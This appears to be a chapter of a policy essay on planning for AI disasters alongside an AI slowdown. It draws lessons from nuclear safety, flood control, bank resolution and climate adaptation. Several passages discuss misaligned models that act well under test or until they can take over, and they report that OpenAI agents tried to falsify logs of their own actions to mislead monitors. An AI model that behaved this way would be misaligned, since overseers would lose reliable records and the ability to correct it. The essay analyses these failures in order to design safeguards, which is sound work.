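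### Whether a backup plan weakens prevention

People who want to slow AI may fear that a government with a good emergency plan will feel safer and do less to prevent the emergency. Economists call this moral hazard. The same fear made some climate campaigners reluctant to discuss adapting to a warmer world. Researchers have tested for moral hazard in experiments on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet or removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

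*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2016) reports an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. The researchers told some of them that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could partly counteract climate change. Participants could then put real money towards reducing carbon emissions. Those who had heard about the spraying contributed more than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

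Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found some support for the opposite worry in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*. They gave some of 984 American adults information about carbon removal, then surveyed them all. People who read about carbon removal in general, or about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, saw climate change as less threatening, and this reduced their support for cutting emissions. The effect was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not make climate change seem less threatening.

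In a third experiment, expecting moral hazard did more harm than moral hazard itself. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups of players tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary mitigation. The others kept contributing even when geoengineering was available. But the deciders expected them to stop, so they tended not to use geoengineering, even though it would have helped the group.

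People's reactions seem to depend on whether the backup sounds frightening or reassuring. Stockpiling medical equipment in case AI helps someone start a pandemic sounds more frightening to me than planting trees, so it might even increase support for prevention. But these experiments measured individuals who had just read a short text or played a game, and none was about AI. A government under pressure from AI companies might respond differently.

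In the worked example, preparedness reduces the average loss from 15 to 13.5 percent of a full catastrophe. Even if it also created false confidence, it would still be worthwhile as long as the total risk stayed below about 16.7 percent. But if extinction is ten times as bad as a survivable catastrophe, preparedness stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. A government could guard against this moral hazard by writing the rules of the slowdown into law, so that officials could not cite an emergency plan as a reason to relax them.

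### The climb to Armageddon

A more radical objection is that partial safety measures can themselves make the eventual disaster worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

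- A safety failure will happen. They suggest counting any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

For example, suppose that without safeguards, the first failure would come in 2028 and kill 20,000 people. Safeguards postpone it until 2032, when AI is much more powerful and the failure would kill 20 million. If we count only these deaths, the safeguards are worthwhile only if they have a better than 99.9 percent chance of preventing the later failure. So the argument can still apply when failure is very likely but not certain.

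Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety system depends on fallible people and equipment. They also argue that getting closer to perfect safety takes ever more precision, whereas causing damage takes little. Even if AI improved defence and attack equally, a temporary lapse in defence would eventually be enough for a disaster.

People could also limit the damage when a failure happens. The paper calls this mitigation, although it corresponds to preparedness. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread. They doubt that such measures would do much in the worst cases, because undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. They also warn that some measures might delay the first failure until AI is stronger. This concern seems reasonable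 for software designed to contain a misbehaving model, since companies might use the software to justify building more powerful models. It hardly applies to a hospital's stock of protective equipment.

Another weakness is that the argument compares only first failures. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, when only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though the first attack then hits the town and is much deadlier. They accept this, but reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters are unavoidable, since an early failure might frighten people into preventing a worse one.

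The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a small disaster would stop development. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to pause some of its training, but it did not produce a general halt. The attack killed nobody, though, and a disaster with thousands of deaths might have a much larger effect.

How well the argument applies also depends on the kind of slowdown. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that many safety advocates mainly want to pause or halt AI, and that chalk is a poor analogy for this. A halt keeps the climber where she is. The analogy fits better when safeguards make companies and governments comfortable enough to keep building stronger models. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a policy that might follow from their argument.

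Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, criticise the suggestion in *AI Survival Stories* that accidents could help win a ban. They doubt that it would be ethical to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, while a very large one might come too late. There might be no warning if a misaligned model behaved well until it was strong enough to take over. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have trouble persuading people afterwards.

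Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they do not support causing or allowing accidents. A government could plan how to use an accident while still doing its best to prevent one. It could draft emergency legislation now, decide what kind of event would trigger it and agree the terms with other countries, so that it would not have to improvise a ban in the weeks after a disaster.

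## See how nuclear power, flood control and banking plan for failure

Nuclear regulators, flood authorities and bank supervisors spend heavily on prevention but assume it will sometimes fail, so they write plans for failure in advance. Real disasters have tested these plans in all three fields, with mixed results. Those results help in judging how much of this planning a government could reuse for AI.

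### Defence in depth at nuclear plants

A typical nuclear reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the outside world: the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the walls of the cooling system and the containment building. Defence in depth means protecting those barriers with successive levels of equipment and procedures, so that if one level fails, the next takes over. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five levels in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

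| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and correct them | Control systems and monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Limit more severe accidents | Improvised cooling, protection of the containment building |
| 5 | Protect the public from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

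Prevention comes first because a plant becomes harder to predict once it leaves its normal state. The IAEA still considers it "inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss off-site emergency plans", even if the first four levels should be enough. Operators also cannot use one level to excuse weakness in another. Good accident management does not justify a flawed design, and a plant may not keep running without one level just because the others still work. The five levels remain the basis of the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

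Having several levels also makes the remaining risk easier to estimate. Suppose a fault should lead to a release no more than once in a million times. With a single safety system, engineers would need about three million tests without a failure to be confident that it was good enough. With three independent systems, each could fail once in a hundred times, since 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 is one in a million. About 300 tests of each without a failure would be enough. The IAEA makes the same point in general terms, but warns that such calculations don't account well for software, safety culture and any single cause that disables several systems.

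The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals on the risk to people living near a plant. Under its 1986 goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either their risk of accidental death or their risk of dying of cancer. Engineers can't easily check a design against those goals, so the NRC uses simpler targets. One is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year (NRC 1997). For a large early release, which could reach people before they had time to leave, the usual benchmark is 1 in 100,000. The original policy had proposed a stricter guideline of 1 in a million for any large release (NRC 1998). The commissioners have insisted that the safety goals are not limits, so a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close.

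These small risks add up across many reactors. The United States has about 94, and if each one just met the core damage target, there would be about one damaged core a century on average, and a 31 percent chance of at least one in 40 years. The worldwide record is worse than the target. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Regulators can compare their calculations with this record, but it is a poor guide to a new plant, because the reactors were old designs and a single tsunami accounts for three of the five damaged cores.

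### Emergency planning zones

In 1976, American state officials asked the federal government which nuclear accident they should prepare for. The options ranged from no planning, because a serious release was so unlikely, to planning for the worst accident physically possible. A task force from the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (1978) that no single accident was an adequate basis for planning.

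The task force instead studied how far the harm from a wide range of accidents could reach, how soon it could start and which radioactive materials would cause it. This led to two emergency planning zones around each plant. Within about 10 miles, officials plan to protect people from the radioactive cloud, mainly by sheltering or evacuating them. Within about 50 miles, they plan to keep contaminated food, milk and water away from the public. Both plans have to allow for a release that starts as little as half an hour after the accident begins.

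The task force used probabilities to help set reasonable bounds, but it refused to pick a probability below which planning was unnecessary. It noted that society plans for other hazards without such a threshold and called emergency planning "a matter of prudence rather than necessity".

The plans are fairly modest. They name the organisations that will respond, set up ways to alert them and the public, specify what to do under given conditions, and provide for training and tests. The NRC and EPA task force did not recommend special stockpiles, fallout shelters or new medical facilities for the public. Officials would extend the same measures beyond 10 miles as needed. The plans therefore mainly require staff time, which makes them easier to justify for an accident that will probably never happen.

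The task force published its report in December 1978, about three months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC made the zones compulsory in 1980, and as of August 2026 its rules still applied them to large reactors. Plant operators maintain the emergency plan for the site, and state and local governments maintain the plan for the area around it. An operator must notify those governments within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and the governments must be able to alert the public within about another 15 minutes.

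In the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether safer reactors needed less emergency planning. NRC staff concluded in *Results of Evaluation of Emergency Planning for Evolutionary and Advanced Reactors* (1997) that the safer designs did not justify changing the requirements. In the accidents that designers had planned for, doses high enough to call for protective action would reach only about 2 miles. A core melt was less likely than in older reactors, but it would do about as much harm if it happened, and a release could still begin within an hour and a half. To shrink the emergency planning zones, the NRC would have had to decide which accidents were too unlikely to plan for and whether more safety at one level could justify less at another, and the staff left both questions open.

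The agency may now be moving towards answering yes to the second question. In July 2026 it proposed letting all reactor types use emergency zones based on each design's risk. The proposal was part of a package that the agency's chairman said would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC (2026)).

### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup equipment. Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9.0 earthquake credible off that coast. Before the accident, the plant's operator, TEPCO, had made trial calculations that gave flood levels similar to those of 2011. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO was still studying the results when the tsunami struck and had added no protection. The agency's director general blamed a widespread assumption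 in Japan that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable".

The water disabled equipment at the first three levels of defence at once. The fourth level depended on instruments, controls and power that the operators no longer had. The cores of three reactors melted, and containment failed at all three.

The plans for protecting the public also had gaps. Japan had separate arrangements for nuclear emergencies and natural disasters, but none for both at once. Earthquake damage made it hard to open the emergency centre 5 km from the plant, and radiation forced the staff out within a few days. Officials had planned to base evacuations on a computer model of radiation doses, but the loss of power at the plant left the model without the data it needed. Instead, they used what they knew about the state of the reactors, and widened the evacuation zone from 2 km to 20 km in about a day.

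More than 100,000 people had to leave. The IAEA found no early health effects from radiation, but dozens of patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the evacuation. A response plan can itself do serious harm, and the agency recommends checking beforehand that protective actions will do more good than harm.

Japan set up a new regulator in 2012. Its rules, in force since 2013, require plants to guard against causes that could disable all their safety systems at once, and to prepare for core damage. Other countries tested their plants against extreme natural hazards and installed more backup power and water. The IAEA advised governments to base evacuation orders on specific conditions at the plant, so that officials would not have to wait for an estimate of the radiation dose.

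### The risk behind a levee

Flood planners have long known that a levee can increase the damage when it fails, because it makes land look safe and people build there. If a levee reduces the chance of a flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 a year, but the amount of property behind it then grows to seven times what it was, the average annual loss rises by 40 percent.

The Netherlands tries to manage flood risk more systematically than most countries. After a flood in 1953 killed about 1,800 people and cost the country around a tenth of its annual output, a government committee weighed the expense of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent. For the most populous region, it settled on dikes designed for a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. Engineers had to extrapolate that level from flood records much shorter than 10,000 years.

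New Dutch flood protection standards came into force in January 2017. As a basic level of protection, they limit the chance of drowning to 1 in 100,000 a year for everyone behind the dikes (Delta Programme, *What are the consequences of the new policy relating to flood risk*). The standards are stricter where a flood could kill many people, do great economic damage or hit infrastructure of national importance (Delta Programme). Westerhof (2019) describes a second calculation, which compares the cost of making floods less likely with the damage avoided.

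The individual risk is the chance of a flood, multiplied by the chance that it kills someone who is there and by the share of people who have not left. Suppose a flood would kill 1 percent of those present and half the population could get out in time. The dike could then fail as often as once in 500 years, since 1/500 × 0.01 × 0.5 is 1 in 100,000. If nobody could leave, the limit would be once in 1,000 years. A good evacuation plan therefore allows a weaker dike. The NRC's staff were reluctant to make this kind of trade between levels in 1997. If planners are too optimistic about evacuation, people get less protection than the law requires.

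Dutch policy has distinguished three layers of flood safety since 2009, according to Deltares' *Steps to reduce the impact of flooding* (2021). The first is prevention, mainly dikes, dunes and storm barriers. The second limits the damage, for example by keeping hospitals off the lowest ground, and the third is disaster management, including evacuation. Water authorities and the national government look after the main defences, municipalities and provinces plan land use, and regional safety authorities prepare evacuations. Legal flood standards apply only to the first layer. The other two rest largely on non-binding policy documents, so they are easier to neglect.

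Even the first layer, the flood defences, is unfinished. *Dutch flood protection policy and measures based on risk assessment* (Jorissen, Kraaij and Tromp, 2016) predicted that roughly half of the main defences would need strengthening under the new standards. Water authorities have to assess the defences every twelve years and report to the minister (HHNK's *Assessing safety*). The law also gives each stretch of dike a signal value and a limit value (PreventionWeb's *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands*). When a dike weakens to the signal value, the authority has to start planning repairs, which should leave enough time to finish them before the dike reaches the limit.

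The Dutch have had to use the third layer. In 1995, about 250,000 people left their homes when high rivers threatened to break through the dikes, though the dikes held.

### New Orleans in 2005

New Orleans did much worse. After a hurricane in 1965, Congress approved a system of levees and floodwalls around the city. The planning scholar Raymond Burby found that 79 percent of the project's claimed benefits came from new building that it would make possible (*Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, 2006), which means the government counted greater exposure to floods as a reason to build the levees.

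Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. Water poured over some levees, and floodwalls along two of the city's canals gave way before the water reached their tops. About 80 percent of New Orleans flooded. The storm killed well over 1,000 people, most of them in Louisiana.

Officials had foreseen much of this. In July 2004 they held an exercise in which a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people, but they had not finished the resulting plans when Katrina arrived. They also knew that around 100,000 residents had no car. The evacuation worked well for those who could drive, and more than a million people left the region. For many of those who couldn't, buses came only after the flood. The city had a plan and a recent rehearsal, but it had not secured the vehicles and drivers that the plan needed.

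### Banks that are allowed to fail

Banking goes further than the other two fields, because its supervisors don't aim to prevent every failure. A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold its assets and paid its debts, so capital absorbs losses before depositors do. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, set its credit-risk formulas so that a bank's losses are expected to exceed its capital about once in a thousand years.

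If 100 banks each had exactly that level of protection and failed independently, the chance of at least one failing each year would be 9.5 percent. But banks hold similar loans and lend to one another, so failures come in clusters. About 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014.

Governments therefore also plan for resolution, the process of closing or restructuring a failing bank while keeping its essential services running. In the United States, the largest banks write resolution plans, known as living wills, and regulators can reject a plan that isn't credible. In Switzerland and the European Union, the authorities write the plan. A typical plan lists the services that must continue, such as payments, and the parts of the bank that could be sold or shut. It also sets out how the bank would get cash, keep key staff and stay connected to payment systems.

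The largest global banks must also hold a reserve for their own failure. Their capital, plus debt that the authorities can write off or turn into shares, must equal at least 18 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. If a bank fails, investors who bought that debt should bear the losses instead of taxpayers.

The plans had a hard test in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan only three months earlier. Its customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day and asked for another $100 billion the next morning, together more than 80 percent of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank later that day. Two days after that, they used an emergency exception to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, including those with far more than the insured limit of $250,000.

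Credit Suisse was a better test, because the Swiss authorities had spent years preparing for its failure. Its main capital ratio was about 14 percent at the end of 2022, well above the minimum, but customers had lost confidence and were withdrawing their money. The authorities had a resolution plan ready but chose not to use it, because the Swiss government feared that resolution would set off an international crisis. Instead, they arranged for UBS to buy the bank, supported by large emergency loans and a government guarantee against some of the losses.

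The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates these rules internationally, concluded later that year that resolution would have been a workable alternative. The years of preparation were useful because they gave the government a fallback if the sale collapsed, and bondholders still lost about 16 billion francs. But officials had to decide over a weekend whether to trust a procedure that nobody had used on a bank of that size.

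### The procedure they share

Despite their differences, planners in these fields do much the same things:

1. They assume that prevention has failed and describe a range of ways it could happen.
2. They estimate how likely or how harmful each kind of failure would be, and set a standard for prevention.
3. They give named organisations the job of responding, with the money and legal powers to do it.
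4. They choose in advance the conditions that will trigger action.
5. They rehearse, and revise the plan after accidents and near misses.

Planners in these fields have also learned to look for a single event that could defeat several defences at once, though often only after such an event has happened. The tsunami at Fukushima was one. In New Orleans, the flood that broke the levees also cut off the people waiting for transport.

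### Does it work for AI?

A government applying this procedure to AI would have three disadvantages: it has no record of past catastrophes for estimating probabilities, an AI failure might have no natural boundary, and there might be no unaffected outside world able to help.

The lack of data rules out anything like the Dutch dike standards for now. A limit of 1 in 100,000 means little if experts disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred. But the American task force of 1978 chose not to base its plans on an agreed probability, and its method carries over fairly well to AI. Planners could consider a range of AI failures, such as a botnet run by misaligned agents, a pandemic started with a model's help, and the sudden loss of a model that hospitals rely on. For each, they could ask how far the harm might spread, how much warning there would be and what responders would need. Their answers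 would be rougher than the task force's, because it had better physics to work with.

Testing safeguards separately also partly works for AI. A company can measure how often its monitoring misses an attempted break-in, even if it has never seen a catastrophe. Three independent safeguards that each missed 1 percent of attempts would all fail together only once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in a thousand comes from a model clever enough to defeat all three, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher.

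That is a serious weakness, because AI safeguards may well have such a common cause of failure. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions in July, which could have misled every monitor that relied on those records. A misaligned model might also behave well whenever it recognised a test, a problem that flood engineers don't face when they inspect a dike. Nuclear engineers deal with common causes by using different kinds of equipment and keeping them physically apart. For AI, this might mean monitors built on another company's model, records that agents cannot edit, and a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on the agents' network. These measures would make it more plausible that the safeguards fail independently, but they wouldn't prove it.

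The lack of a boundary is a harder problem. A nuclear planner can draw a circle around the plant, but copies of an AI model could be running on several continents within hours. Distance is little help here, so planners could instead sort organisations by how much they depend on the affected systems. A power grid that could run for a week without outside networks would be safer than one that couldn't, wherever the attack began.

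Time matters even more for frontier AI than for a reactor. American nuclear plants have 15 minutes to report an emergency. After Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, OpenAI took four days to connect the attack to its own agents. A prompt-reporting rule doesn't require an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and companies could practice following it now. Silicon Valley Bank's collapse also shows that the next failure may not move at the same speed as earlier ones.

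Outside help would be available after many AI disasters, such as a cyberattack on one country's hospitals. In a worldwide disaster, help could be scarce, and the helpers might depend on the same networks or models as the victims. The emergency centre near Fukushima had a similar problem on a small scale. Responders to an AI emergency would need radios, printed instructions and software that worked without the affected AI. In an existential catastrophe no help would come, so protection would depend entirely on the fourth level, containing the models in time. AI planners therefore have reason to invest more in containment than nuclear planners would.

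A slowdown mainly strengthens the first level, and officials who secured one would soon face calls to spend less on the others. The Dutch can make that kind of trade-off because they have estimates for both dikes and evacuation, although the estimates may be wrong. For AI, the NRC's 1997 position seems wiser. If a slowdown makes a catastrophe less likely but no less harmful, the emergency plan should stay much the same until there is good evidence of how far the probability has fallen.

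The levee effect is another reason to keep the plan. A slowdown might reassure hospitals, banks and power companies that AI was under control, and they might rely on existing models for more of their essential work. A single faulty or hijacked model could then do far more damage, even if no company had built anything more capable. Regulators could watch for this by tracking which essential services would stop if a particular model went offline.

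The case of Credit Suisse suggests that a government with the legal power and a written plan to shut down a dangerous model might still hesitate because millions of people were using it. Bank regulators try to make a bank's closure bearable by working out beforehand how its essential services would continue. An AI company could file a similar plan, showing who can switch each model off, where all the copies are and which other suppliers could take over serving its most important customers. Regulators could then test the plan by switching a model off for an hour on a quiet day.

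## See how climate policy plans for warming it does not prevent

Climate planners are preparing for a failure that has already begun, whereas planners for dikes and banks prepare for failures that may never come, since most dikes hold and most banks survive. Governments have slowed the growth of greenhouse gas emissions without stopping it, and people are already dying in worse heatwaves and floods. An AI slowdown that only partly worked could leave governments in a similar position.

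### Mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage

In climate policy, mitigation means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. Adaptation means adjusting to the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls, planting crops that tolerate drought or warning people about heatwaves. Loss and damage is the harm that neither prevents, such as a village lost to the sea. Mitigation corresponds to slowing frontier AI, and most adaptation corresponds to preparedness. Loss and damage has no established counterpart in AI policy. Governments have not agreed who should pay the victims if a frontier model causes a disaster abroad.

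The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after mitigation and adaptation. It adds that adaptation can move risk from one group to another. A sea wall may protect one beach and speed up erosion on the next. Similarly, a large bank that defends itself well against AI-run cyberattacks may drive the attackers towards smaller banks.

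The IPCC also recognises hard and soft limits to adaptation. At a hard limit, no adaptation can prevent an intolerable risk. At a soft limit, suitable measures may exist, but the people who need them can't currently get them.

Warm-water coral reefs face a hard limit. Warming of 1.5°C would destroy at least 70 percent of them and 2°C would destroy 99 percent, according to figures in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. No amount of money can keep the sea around a whole reef cool. Many small farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America have reached a soft limit. Irrigation and crop insurance would help them, but they can't afford either.

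The distinction between soft and hard limits also applies to AI. A hospital that can't treat patients when its software fails has reached a soft limit, which money and training could overcome. If a superintelligence had already taken control, responders would face a hard limit, and only prevention would have helped. The IPCC expects more people and ecosystems to reach their limits as the world warms, and responders could likewise reach theirs as AI models get stronger. Responders who could break up a botnet run by today's agents might be unable to stop one run by the next generation. Slowing AI would then make preparedness more valuable, because responders could handle more of the possible disasters.

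### From pledges to a range of warming

Climate planners can prepare for mitigation that only partly succeeds. Modellers work out the emissions and warming that would follow from what governments have promised and from what they are doing now. Local planners then estimate what that warming would do to their coast or city and design defences to match.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) updates its warming projections every year. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was heading for about 4°C above pre-industrial levels by the end of the century. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C, and meeting the latest pledges in full would lower that to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Mitigation has therefore cut expected warming by more than a degree, but much warming remains to adapt to. Carbon Brief's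 *UNEP* (2026) reports that the lowest peak still within reach is 1.7–1.8°C.

Projections of warming are imprecise. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C, partly because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Meeting the targets for 2030 and 2035 would lower the central figure by only 0.1°C. Keeping every promise that governments have announced, including net zero emissions, would lower it to 1.9°C. The estimates also change. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put warming under governments' pledges at 2.3–2.5°C, so a city that had planned for that range would have needed to revise its plans a year later.

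UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to its summary of the 2026 report, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Nobody can give a comparable figure for the risk from another year of racing to build stronger AI.

### A sea wall for several levels of warming

Suppose the sea has a 1-in-1,000 chance of overtopping a coastal town's wall in any year, and a 1-in-1,000 flood there reaches half a metre higher than a 1-in-100 flood. Every half metre of sea-level rise then makes overtopping about ten times as likely. The table applies this rule to the IPCC's 2021 projections of sea-level rise between about 2000 and 2100.

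| Warming by late century | Sea-level rise: central estimate (likely range) | Yearly chance of overtopping: central estimate | Yearly chance at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.51 m (0.40–0.69 m) | 1 in 95 | 1 in 42 |
| 3°C | 0.61 m (0.50–0.81 m) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 24 |
| 4°C | 0.70 m (0.58–0.92 m) | 1 in 40 | 1 in 14 |

The town needs a higher wall whichever row turns out to be right. The uncertainty within each row is larger than the difference between neighbouring rows, so a better forecast of warming would not be enough to determine how high to build it. The projections also leave out rapid ice-sheet collapse, which the IPCC could not rule out and which would raise the sea further.

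The town has three options, with invented prices:

- Raise the wall by 0.5 metres for $100 million. If that proves too low, replacing it later will cost another $150 million.
- Raise it by 0.9 metres now for $160 million.
- Raise it by 0.5 metres for $115 million, on foundations strong enough to carry another 0.4 metres. Adding the extra height later will cost $50 million.

If p is the chance that the town will need the extra height, the expected costs are 100 + 150p, 160 and 115 + 50p. The adjustable wall is the cheapest if p is between 15 and 90 percent. In the IPCC's projections, the chance of the sea rising by more than half a metre is about 50 percent with 2°C of warming and a little over 80 percent with 3°C. The adjustable wall is the cheapest in both cases, so councillors who disagree about how much warming to expect could still agree on what to build. With 4°C of warming, the highest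 wall might be slightly cheaper.

London's flood planners work in much this way. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, from 2012, assumes about 0.9 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 but includes options for up to 2.7 metres. The agency monitors the sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

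AI planners could copy the adjustable wall. For example, a government might set up a small emergency team now and sign contracts that let it call in many more specialists later. The 15-to-90-percent result is encouraging because AI experts disagree so much about probabilities, and a good plan may not need a precise estimate of them.

But an adjustable sea wall works only if the town can raise it before the water arrives. The town has decades of warning about sea-level rise. If an AI emergency team took a year to expand and dangerous models appeared six months after the first clear sign, the government would have to pay for the full-sized team from the start. A slowdown could help by lengthening the warning time.

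### Adaptation as surrender

Many climate campaigners once saw adaptation as giving up. Al Gore, then a US senator, called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*. Part of the worry was moral hazard, the fear that a backup plan would weaken prevention. By 2008 Gore had changed his mind, telling *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help.

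By then, adaptation had long been the "poor cousin" of mitigation, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay on AI by a writer who has spent most of a career on climate change. Adaptation had arrived late and underfunded in many of the places that needed it most.

It is hard to say how many lives or how much money an earlier start on adaptation would have saved, but individual measures give some idea. A heatwave killed about 15,000 people in France in 2003, when the country had no national plan for extreme heat. It introduced one the next year. During another severe heatwave in July 2006, there were about 2,100 extra deaths. The epidemiologist Anne Fouillet and colleagues estimated that, based on past experience, there would have been about 6,400. Greater public awareness after 2003 probably helped as well as the plan, and France's lack of preparation may not have been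 due to campaigners' distaste for adaptation. But the plan used mostly simple measures, such as warnings and visits to isolated old people, which France could have introduced years earlier.

Funding for climate adaptation is still short. Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, according to UNEP figures in Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026). In 2024 they received $28.2 billion to $31.7 billion in international public finance, about a tenth of that amount and only a billion dollars more than the year before. Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple this support by 2035, but even that would cover only 20 to 29 percent of the need after inflation. The $305 billion also excludes private companies' needs, which could double the total.

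Moral objections to adaptation can't explain most of this gap, because they had largely faded by 2008. Rich countries have been reluctant to pay, and UNEP also blames weak institutions for holding up projects. Even if AI planners persuaded everyone that preparedness was respectable, they would still have to get it funded.

### The loss and damage fund

Paying for harm after it happens has proved harder still. In 1991 Vanuatu, on behalf of small island states, proposed an international insurance pool against sea-level rise. Richer countries resisted such ideas for decades, largely because they feared liability for their past emissions. When the Paris Agreement recognised loss and damage in 2015, governments added that this gave no basis for liability or compensation.

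Governments set up institutions for loss and damage well before the money was available. They created a mechanism to study the subject in 2013 and a network for technical help in 2019, according to Hong (2026), in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*. They agreed to set up a fund in 2022, 31 years after Vanuatu's proposal, and launched it in 2023. The fund's first call for proposals, in November 2025, offered $250 million.

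At that point, countries had pledged a little under $800 million and paid in about half. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino had estimated that by 2030 developing countries would suffer $290 billion to $580 billion a year in climate damage beyond what they could adapt to. The pledges would cover about a day of that at most. A year later, pledges were still scarce and requests far exceeded the money available, according to SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026). At the climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, Hong reports, rich and poor countries were still arguing about how large and how predictable the support should be.

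Governments would probably find it easier to agree on who pays for an AI disaster before one happens, when no country or company is facing a specific bill. There are also far fewer potential payers than there are for climate damage.

### Lessons for AI

*Notes from the other existential risk* draws on this history to argue that AI safety advocates should not treat preparedness as a competitor to prevention. The essay cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research group, who argue that controlling which AI systems companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks beneficial uses. They therefore want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm that a given level of AI capability would cause.

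This argument is strongest for models that outsiders can already download. It is weaker for a superintelligence that nobody has built yet, because a few companies and governments can still prevent the danger, and adapting to it might be impossible.

The essay also warns against counting on a crisis to produce action. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to changes that matched the scale of the problem. Drawing on the philosopher Roman Krznaric, the essay argues that rapid change needs a popular movement and ready-made ideas as well as a crisis, and that AI governance mainly lacks the movement. That seems a little too pessimistic about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did pause some training and Congress had three bills on frontier AI before it within five months. The argument is still a good reason not to rely on an accident to frighten everyone into a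 halt.

China refused binding emissions targets for years, and many climate campaigners dismissed it as a wrecker, but it now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. The essay suggests that China could become a constructive partner on AI too, though not one to trust without verification. Solar panels are limited evidence for this because making them is profitable, while slowing AI would mean giving up a possible advantage.

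The comparison with climate change is imperfect in several ways, as the essay acknowledges. Billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases, whereas only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen states matter for frontier AI. That should make AI easier to control, at least until open-weight developers or cheaper training methods spread the most dangerous abilities. But AI, unlike fossil fuels, might help cure diseases such as cancer, and its possible benefits are so large that people may reject a long slowdown even if they accept that it would reduce the risk.

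Climate scientists also spent decades building a consensus that reassured policymakers. A town that wants a higher sea wall can cite the IPCC's likely range for sea-level rise, but AI planners have no comparable consensus to cite when a finance ministry asks why they need the money.

Time may be the most important difference. Gore publicly changed his mind about adaptation about 16 years after he criticized it. In Gan's main example, the entire takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. A government that waited to see how well a slowdown worked before preparing might have no time left to train responders.

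## Choose a scale when AI risk has no agreed measure

Climate planners disagree about how much the world will warm, but they all measure warming in degrees. A government that slows frontier AI for a year can say that stronger models will arrive later, but not how much safer people are. It lacks a graded measure, meaning an agreed scale that shows partial success and relates it to expected harm. There are several candidates for AI, but each meets only some of these requirements.

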